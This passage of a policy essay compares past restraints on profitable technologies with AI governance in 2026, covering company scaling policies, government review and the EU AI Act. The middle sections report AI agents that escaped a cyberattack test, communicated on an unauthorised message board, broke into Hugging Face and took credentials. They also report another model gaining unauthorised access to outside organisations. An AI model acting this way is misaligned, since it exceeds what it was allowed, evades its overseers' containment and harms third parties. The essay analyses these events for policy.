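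Governments soon used this power. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996. In 2007 they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes, by about a decade. Many of the technical experts worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, so they had an interest in the result, but they also knew which substitutes worked. A company that had already switched also had reason to contradict one that said switching was impossible.

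The procedure worked on products that were still widely used and profitable. But falling costs helped, and the experts could only speed up a change that governments had already accepted. A similar procedure would be less effective for a technology whose makers had nothing else to sell.

### How liability puts future harm into today's price

Regulators have to decide in advance what is safe enough, whereas liability law leaves that choice to companies and makes them pay if they are wrong. The technology in the earlier example yields 1 unit a year and carries a 1% annual chance of a loss of 150. If its owner has to insure against the whole loss, the premium will be at least 1.5 units a year. Even before any accident, the owner then loses money every year and has to make the technology safer or give it up.

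Medical devices provide some evidence that this can work. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied established types of device after the FDA relaxed its rules for them. When the agency moved low-risk devices into the class that needs little review, manufacturers could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the stricter rules. Serious injuries and malfunctions then fell, mainly among products from larger firms. Small firms can escape a big claim by going bankrupt, so they had less reason to improve.

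Moving riskier devices from the strictest class to the middle one raised patent filings and device submissions by 140–315%, with no statistically significant rise in serious harm. Some increase remains possible, because Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* described an earlier version's safety results for this group as mixed and somewhat noisy. All the devices were also familiar types, and engineers had had years to find their faults.

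Liability can also be excessive. Philipson and Sun cite an estimate that liability costs, at their peak, made up about 90% of the price of a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Parents had sued over brain damage that later research mostly did not trace to the vaccine. In 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate injured children without a lawsuit against the maker.

### Where liability fails

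The premium in the example is only as accurate as the insurer's estimate of the risk. An insurer that neglects a rare loss will charge too little, as AIG did when it guaranteed mortgage debt before 2008.

Delay weakens the incentive further. If each year of use is instead certain to cause 1.5 units of damage thirty years later, an owner who discounts the future at 5% a year counts that damage as 0.35 units today, so the technology still looks profitable. Managers who expect to have retired by then may ignore the damage, and victims may be unable to prove which company's product made them ill.

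Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A company with assets of 20 units cannot pay more than 20, so a 1% chance each year of a loss of 150 costs it an average of 0.2 units a year instead of 1.5. The American asbestos company Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and since 1995 the trust that took over its debts has paid victims no more than 10% of the value of their claims. Some insurers had refused to sell life insurance to asbestos workers by 1918, but others went on insuring the manufacturers against lawsuits. Claims on those policies helped bring the Lloyd's of London insurance market close to collapse in the 1990s.

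The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* notes that even when victims win compensation, insurance may pay most of it. It recommends assurance bonds, for which a company deposits money before it starts and gets it back only if the damage does not occur. The money is then available even if the company goes bankrupt, but a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe would tie up more money than most companies have.

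### Compulsory cover and capped liability

Most countries with reactors try to solve these problems through nuclear liability law. They make the operator pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and require it to hold insurance or other funds in advance. In return, many countries cap the amount the operator must pay.

The United States introduced its version in 1957, because private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover and companies would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. Operators now buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides who pays for any damage above that total. Because each owner may have to pay for another's accident, they all have a reason to care how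 safely the others operate.

The cap also works as a subsidy. If a disaster would cost $160 billion, operators would pay only a tenth of it, so the price of electricity leaves out the risk of damage above the cap. Congress meant the law to last ten years but has kept extending it, most recently to 2065.

Removing the cap on liability does not ensure that an operator can pay for the damage it causes. Japan set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but required the owner of the Fukushima plant to hold only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the government had to take control of the company to keep it solvent.

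### Which checks hold when the product is popular

| Institution | Who must show what, and when | Power to stop | Main weakness in good times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval since 1962 | The maker shows safety and benefit before sale | Drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it | Pressure on staff and deadlines |
| Aircraft certification | The maker shows safety before use | Regulator can refuse approval or ground the fleet | Reliance on the maker's own staff |
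| Accident investigation | Investigators show the cause after a failure | None; they recommend | Regulator may wait |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Expert panels report at least every four years | Governments can impose faster cuts | Needs workable substitutes |
| Liability and insurance | Victims usually show harm after it occurs | None directly; a high premium can deter | Underpriced risk, caps and bankruptcy |

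Drug approval has the strongest record, partly because it comes before sale. When Kelsey delayed thalidomide, Merrell had salespeople waiting, but it had no American sales to lose and no American patients relied on the drug. When the FAA considered grounding the 737 MAX, hundreds were in service and airlines had built their schedules around them. Refusing approval would have been easier to justify than grounding the planes, even on the same evidence of danger.

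Requiring proof before sale is much less effective against harm that appears only after sale. Trials with a few thousand patients can miss a rare side effect, and few last long enough to reveal a cancer that takes thirty years to develop. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA must decide whether to withdraw something that doctors and patients already value, which puts it in a position much closer to the FAA's in 2018. Accident investigators and the Montreal panels help at this stage because they keep producing evidence whether or not anyone is worried, though someone else still has to act on it.

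Of the three, liability depends least on a regulator's courage, because an insurer can raise its price without a minister's approval. But it works best for harms that are frequent, quick and small enough for a company to pay for, such as faults in familiar medical devices. For rare disasters and delayed harms, insurers either set the premium too low or cannot set one at all. Governments that want a technology also tend to shield its makers from the largest claims, as Congress did for nuclear power before the first large American commercial reactor opened.

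## How far the AI boom fits the pattern

Historians can say that lead and asbestos were restrained too late, because the warnings about them proved right. Nobody knows yet which warnings about AI are right, so it is too early to say whether restraint of AI is overdue. But researchers can already check whether the four causes of delay are at work in the AI boom.

The gravest danger people warn about is the tail risk that AI systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone. People also warn that criminals could use AI to break into computer networks, a harm that would appear quickly. If AI takes over the tasks on which young people learn a trade, the damage may take years to show.

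### What people can see

By August 2025, 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) reports that about a third of large American firms were using AI by February 2026.

AI has also produced scientific results. In 2024 two researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Few people follow either field, but these results make promises of later medical and technical gains easier to believe.

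The visible benefits of AI do not yet include higher productivity across the whole economy. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, reports that experiments consistently find workers do particular tasks better with AI. But productivity in the industries most exposed to AI has kept to much the same trend as before. According to the note, most of the measurable gains come from spending on data centres and chips, because the economy is still building the technology.

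### The argument that the economy depends on AI

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has made the bluntest argument that America cannot afford to slow AI down. In November 2025 he cited a report that AI investment accounted for nearly half of American growth in the first half of that year. He said a reversal would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards". He then had to explain that he was not asking for a bailout (Asianet Newsable, 2025, *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*). By May 2026 he had gone further, saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

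Sacks said that AI accounted for 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026. Adding up all investment in information-processing equipment, software and research gives roughly that figure, since it contributed 1.52 percentage points when the economy grew by 2%. But the total includes ordinary office computers and research unrelated to AI, and it ignores imports. When an American company installs a chip made in Taiwan, statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import, because GDP measures only domestic production.

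Soto and his colleagues tried to correct for imports, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results. In the first quarter of 2026, AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth, or roughly 35%. In the last quarter of 2025 it contributed only 0.14 points, because imports offset most of the 0.75 points from investment. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts annualized growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.3%. AI-related investment and AI-related imports again roughly offset each other in that quarter, according to a calculation in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

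Even a corrected share of growth can mislead, because almost any industry can look indispensable in a quarter when the economy barely grows. The chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, puts growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.2%, so AI's 0.14 points would be about 70% of it.

These shares also don't show what would happen without AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software were 4% of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. He added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half of the difference (Fortune, 2025). Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, likewise points out that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. There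 is some evidence that AI is crowding out other investment. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that businesses in some areas cannot find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since early 2025.

Suppose AI investment is 4% of the economy and grows by 25% a year, and half of it is spent on imports. It would add half a percentage point to annual growth. If a new rule held investment at its current level, growth would be half a point lower, even though AI spending would still be at a record high. If investment instead fell by a quarter, it would subtract half a point from growth rather than adding half a point, so growth would be one point lower. An economy growing at 2% would keep growing in either case.

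Rising share prices could make the effect larger, because many Americans own shares and spend more when their value rises. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and this extra consumer spending together add more than a percentage point to growth. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026, growth would be about two thirds of a point lower.

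The dependence argument is therefore a fair warning about a sudden collapse in AI investment. It is much weaker against a rule that would delay one model for testing, since the data centres would still be built. But it becomes more accurate with time. If AI investment grew to 8% of the economy, every figure in the example would double, and a government that had waited would find restraint harder for the reason Collingridge gave.

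### Money in politics

By Olson's logic, an industry with this much to gain should organise to protect its gains, and the AI industry has done so. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2026 Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, told a Federal Reserve conference that regulation could limit AI's economic benefits, according to *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026).

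AI companies are spending money on both sides of the debate over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic, another leading AI company, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The makers of leaded petrol were not divided in this way in the 1920s. Anthropic may still be acting in its own interest, since rules can hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, as General Motors and DuPont both found.

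AI companies also control much of the evidence about their products, as the lead industry did for forty years. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They published critical findings, which the Bureau of Mines could not have done in 1924 without Ethyl's approval. But the researchers depended on access that OpenAI chose to give them.

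### Warnings from the makers

The second explanation fits AI badly in one respect, because many of the warnings come from inside the industry. Robert Kehoe spent decades assuring the public that lead was safe, but in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies called openly for a slowdown, according to Lightscape Partners' *The AI Rundown* (2026), an investors' newsletter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was ready to decelerate.

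In September Sacks said of fears that AI will harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic", in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He also replied to the companies that none of them needs the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this reply as exposing the companies' insincerity. They may be insincere, but even a sincere company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its rivals, while everyone would share any resulting safety. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's argument that slowing AI would halt the economy, since that would happen whether the companies or the government made the decision.

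AI companies behave more like Rajan's fund managers, who knowingly took a risk to avoid falling behind, than like people who neglect one. People who say their product could cause extinction have clearly considered that possibility. Neglect may still explain the behavior of their investors and customers, and of officials who hear such warnings every month and see nothing happen.

The public is worried as well. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if that meant slower development. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) cites an international survey in which Americans were more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries.

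Prosperity does not seem to have made the public complacent. The evidence fits Olson's account, in which millions of people can want something and still lose to a few who care more about the outcome. It also supports the idea that visible benefits protect a technology less when people don't feel they share in them. The profits from data centres go to their owners, and someone who uses a chatbot for free may still fear for her job.

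### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. It had switched off their usual refusals for the test. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises Greenblatt's inquiry with METR, an independent evaluator. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

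The known damage was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, some internal credentials and parts of Hugging Face's systems, but that the company found no unauthorised changes to its released software.

The break-in had most of the features of Birkland's focusing events. It was sudden and rare, it harmed an identifiable company, and the public learned of it soon after officials did. But it killed nobody and produced no image comparable to an oil-covered bird or a map of the ozone hole.

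Companies reacted within weeks. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes. OpenAI published two technical reports, and Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training, according to Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Officials turned to existing laws. California sued OpenAI in November, and the European Commission was preparing investigations.

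Only Anthropic's pause came close to restraint, and it was temporary and voluntary. Nvidia's alliance dealt with protecting software from agents, while the employees who wanted a slowdown were asking whether to keep building more capable ones. New York State's response to the Bayway deaths was as narrow as the alliance's. Birkland's research suggests that the outcome will depend on who has a proposal ready, and the security industry had one within days.

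### When AI shares fell

If booms weaken caution, caution should return when a boom falters. A fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 was a first test of this idea. At the end of October Baker warned that the economy was vulnerable to a collapse of what he called the AI bubble, and in November the Bank of England also warned about the financial risks of the boom.

Financial caution had therefore partly returned, although the Bank of England's warning, like Rajan's, did not require anyone to lend less. These worries were about losing money. An investor who sells a chip company's shares because its profits may disappoint is not judging whether AI systems might escape control.

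A slump could even make restraint less likely. Kahn and Kotchen found that Americans cared less about climate change when unemployment rose, and a government facing a recession may be reluctant to restrict its largest source of investment. Sacks's claim that a reversal would risk a recession would then be at its most persuasive. But if investors no longer wanted to build data centres, little would be lost by stopping some of them. In Dagher's history of finance, rules tended to tighten after a bust, but those rules concerned the lending that had caused it.

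It is too early to tell how far the AI boom fits the pattern. The economy was growing fast in the quarter before share prices fell, and a drop in share prices does not end a boom if use and investment are still rising.

### Late knowledge and the price of slowing down

AI's security harms appear quickly. The agents were active at Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. According to ElcomSoft, a security software firm, the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later. Regulators can learn quickly from harms like this, and the third explanation does little to justify delay.

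The pattern applies better to AI's effects on work and to loss of control over AI. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers through slower hiring instead of layoffs. Nobody can identify the person who would have filled a job that a firm never advertised, and a shortage of experienced staff would appear only years later. An AI system that behaved well in testing but badly once it had more power would also have a reassuring record until it was too late. Parson thinks Collingridge's dilemma is most serious where a technology's effects depend on how people behave with it, which is true of most uses of AI.

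AI is becoming entrenched much faster than asbestos did. ChatGPT, which made the technology popular, appeared in late 2022. According to research that Axios cites, AI-related products made up 23% of American imports by 2025, up from 15% two years before.

The fourth explanation, that societies act when acting becomes easy, is harder to apply because AI has no equivalent of a new refrigerant. The nearest substitute for a dangerous model is a safer one that does the same work, and nobody has a reliable way to build that yet. Rivalry between countries makes acting harder still. In June 2026 Sacks warned that excessive regulation could erase America's lead of six to nine months over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). DuPont responded to a similar worry by pressing for a broad treaty.

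Spray cans accounted for much of the danger from CFCs, but people could give them up with little loss. AI may have similar uses. One might be testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with its refusals switched off, on computers connected to the outside world. If governments cannot restrict even such uses, the loss of AI's benefits is a poor explanation for their failure.

### The case against restraint

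The comparison so far has assumed that restraint would help if societies could manage it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms must redesign their work before they gain much from the technology.

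Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophic loss of control "speculative", meaning that the real risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100%, and more observations could settle which. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research on loss of control before restricting anyone.

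They also expect ordinary business practice to catch dangerous systems. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owner would stop using it long before letting it run a factory. They accept that leading models have sometimes behaved deceptively, but regard this as an engineering problem that better testing can manage.

Besides doubting the danger, they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate the market, so one flaw could affect everyone who relied on the same model. They also argue that estimates of the risk cannot support a cost-benefit calculation, because they rest on personal judgement and differ by a factor of ten or more. Finally, they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

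They favour resilience instead, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it starts. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Restrictions would therefore gain little time and would have to become steadily harsher. Governments could make better use of that time by checking orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws.

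The July break-in supports both sides. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer, so safety limits hindered a defender. But the agents did their damage during a test, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system must prove itself before it gets real power holds only if the test environment is secure.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts some of the policies proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* but rejects the reasoning behind them. It argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The financial histories suggest the same doubt, since people also see a long period of gradual change before a crash.

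Resilience also has a political weakness, which the two men partly acknowledge when they blame its neglect on a federal government that struggles to pass laws and coordinate its agencies. But resilience is a form of prevention, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward presidents for preparing for disasters. A society that rarely restrains a technology while its benefits are accumulating may be just as unlikely to pay for defences against it.

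### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, whose work suggests that richer people should want more safety, applied the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He considers a case in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains, but consumption then stops growing.

Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 10% rise in consumption is then worth about 10% ÷ 6, or 1.7%, of the value of being alive. That exceeds the 1% risk, so society should start. The ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption, *v*, rises as people grow richer, so each further 10% adds less to lives that are already good. Society should continue only while 10% ÷ *v* is more than 1%, and should stop when *v* reaches 10.

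How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's level, and *v* reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. If well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is just 57% higher.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction accepted |
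|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of today's | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 35% | 8 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 25% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 12.5% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The same growth and danger can thus justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a one-in-fifty chance. Costa and Kahn's wage data are a rough guide to which row is realistic. If the value of life rises by 1.5% to 1.7% for every 1% rise in income, as their data suggest, the model's result is close to the second row, with 8 to 11 years of use and a 7–10% chance of extinction. But the data come from workers who accepted small extra risks to themselves, and people may not treat human extinction as just a larger version of that risk.

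At a yearly risk of 2%, society should not start in any row of the table. If AI added only 1% a year to consumption, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 0.17% a year. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology therefore need to believe that it is also very safe, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

In the third row, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. If well-being instead grows with the logarithm of consumption, it has no upper limit, and a large enough gain in consumption would justify almost any risk of extinction.

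Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also cures diseases, because they would then be risking lives to extend lives. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years at today's living standards, a person who cared only about people now alive, and valued later years as much as earlier ones, would accept up to a 50% risk. Someone who also counted future generations would accept far less.

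Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can say what the yearly risk is. They are right that the model cannot settle policy without that number, and estimates of it fall on both sides of the thresholds. But a government that rejects all such numbers still has to choose, and if it lets AI development continue, it is also acting on a view of the danger.

### Slower adoption when there is no way back

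In Jones's model, society can stop whenever it chooses. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine what happens if it can't in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model a new technology that raises productivity but may be dangerous, and people learn only over time whether it is. If it is, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

Suppose that adopting AI everywhere this year would yield 10, and that there is a 20% chance it is dangerous. Everyone will know whether it is by the end of the year. If it is dangerous, half the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the lasting damage would be 150 if none could. The expected damage is 0.2 × 0.5 × 150 = 15, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so society should wait. If every industry could switch back in time, the expected damage would be zero and society should adopt at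 once.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude from this reasoning that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, because they assume that damage grows with the technology's power. If AI will soon be twice as powerful, the damage in the example rises to 300 and the expected damage to 30, while the loss from waiting a year stays at 10. Rapid growth would then be a reason for more patience, whereas the dependence argument treats it as a reason for less.

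In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster. Private firms adopt too fast because each counts its own profits but not all the damage it may do to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the riskiest industries until people know more, and allowing it sooner where a mistake would do less harm.

The example assumes that people learn by waiting. If they learn mainly by using the technology, as Wildavsky argued, a society that waits will learn little during the year. A small trial could provide that knowledge at a fraction of the risk, provided that any harm stays within the trial.

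## Which of these institutions could work for AI

Acemoglu and Lensman's slow start would need an institution to enforce it, because private firms would move faster. Automatic rules, proof before sale, independent investigation and liability have all held back profitable products elsewhere. By December 2026 each had at least a partial counterpart in AI, and the boom had already tested several. They can be compared on the features that distinguished Spain's reserves from the idle capital buffers: what triggers the rule, what happens if nobody acts, who makes the estimates, and how easily someone can override the rule.

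### Anthropic's promise to pause

The nearest equivalent of Spain's automatic reserves is a company's promise to add safeguards when its models reach a stated level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and release.

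The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter protections because it could no longer show that the weapons risk was low. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to misuse without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He works at Anthropic and led the policy's later rewrite.

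That rewrite, on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that they were safe, but the tests did not prove them dangerous either. Stronger models were available before longer studies ended. The company also said that politics had turned against regulation, and that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

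These reasons rested on a claim about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The outcome depends on how rivals respond. Suppose two companies each add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe. If one pauses and the other doesn't change, the total falls from 2 points to 1. The total rises only if the rival takes the paused company's customers and staff and becomes more than twice as dangerous. But if the careful company adds only 0.2 points, its pause increases the total once the rival's risk rises by more than a fifth. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a company that really is much safer than its rivals.

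Karnofsky adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models were just below the next thresholds. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and meeting the requirements might then have meant stopping for years. Frankel found the same problem in the budget forecasts of European governments under a deficit limit.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic simply broke its commitments. The promise had always been weaker than it looked, since the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The next version widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to think that honesty about constraints was better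 than a promise the company would not keep. They still expect it to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they argue that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, and when every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. In a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for, it may pause but does not have to.

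The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out, so that researchers would work at half their old speed without AI tools and at full speed with them. AI would then account for half of all progress without crossing the threshold. The change is defensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, but the July policy was the ninth version in under three years and the fifth in 2026. The chief executive and another company officer propose each change, and the board approves it.

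### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires enough safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level in hacking for an unreleased model, Astra. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security standards.

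OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also halted some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the July break-in, and held back a large training run until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI restrained its flagship product during a boom, partly because a written rule required it.

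Astra did look safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself. It also credits several long-running lines of research for the improvement, so the pause may explain little of it.

The restraint was also narrow. Product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. An internal safety group made recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders had the final say. The 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) noted. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models were reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).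 The rewrite could make the rules stricter, but the Bank of Spain's experience in 2005 is a reason to watch how they change.

The two companies' records suggest that companies obey voluntary triggers when doing so delays them by weeks, but Anthropic gave up its commitment when it expected the delay to last years.

### Approval before release in the United States

Drug approval had the strongest record of the older institutions, and in June 2026 a US executive order set up something that resembled it, a "voluntary framework" for the government to review advanced models. Just Security points out that the order creates no licensing power and cites no law that would allow one, so the courts would quickly block a permit requirement.

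That month the Commerce Department instead used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, against Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) quotes the company as hoping this would not become "the long-term default".

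In this case, a government that opposed AI regulation imposed binding restraints on popular products during a boom. The four explanations would not have predicted this, except that officials feared hacking, which does its damage quickly and is easy to picture. They took no comparable step against slower or less familiar dangers.

The arrangement is a weak institution. A drug company knows what it must prove and to whom. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so AI companies cannot show that they meet its standard. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had hired none of the experts it needed. If officials do nothing, a company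 can release its model, much as a drug maker could release a drug before 1962.

The reviewers also answer to a president who wants AI to grow quickly. They could approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, and the James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use its approval to extract unrelated concessions. When Merrell complained to Frances Kelsey's superiors, she could at least cite a law. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that some members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August. But the White House's power over releases was still improvised.

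### The European Union's standing powers

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a rule that works by default, because its duties for general-purpose models apply without anyone first having to decide that the boom has become dangerous. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's safety law uses a similar threshold of 10²⁶. Anyone with the records can check whether a model has crossed such a threshold, but it may measure the wrong thing, as the credit gap did. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year, so an equally dangerous successor would fall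 below California's threshold.

The Commission has begun to use its powers. It sent questions to OpenAI about the July break-in, and to Anthropic about a model that gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Commission sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month.

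Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. That makes sense for most products, because they pose little danger to the public before they are sold. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. If the exemption applies to such tests, the Act's strongest powers take effect only after some of the danger has arisen.

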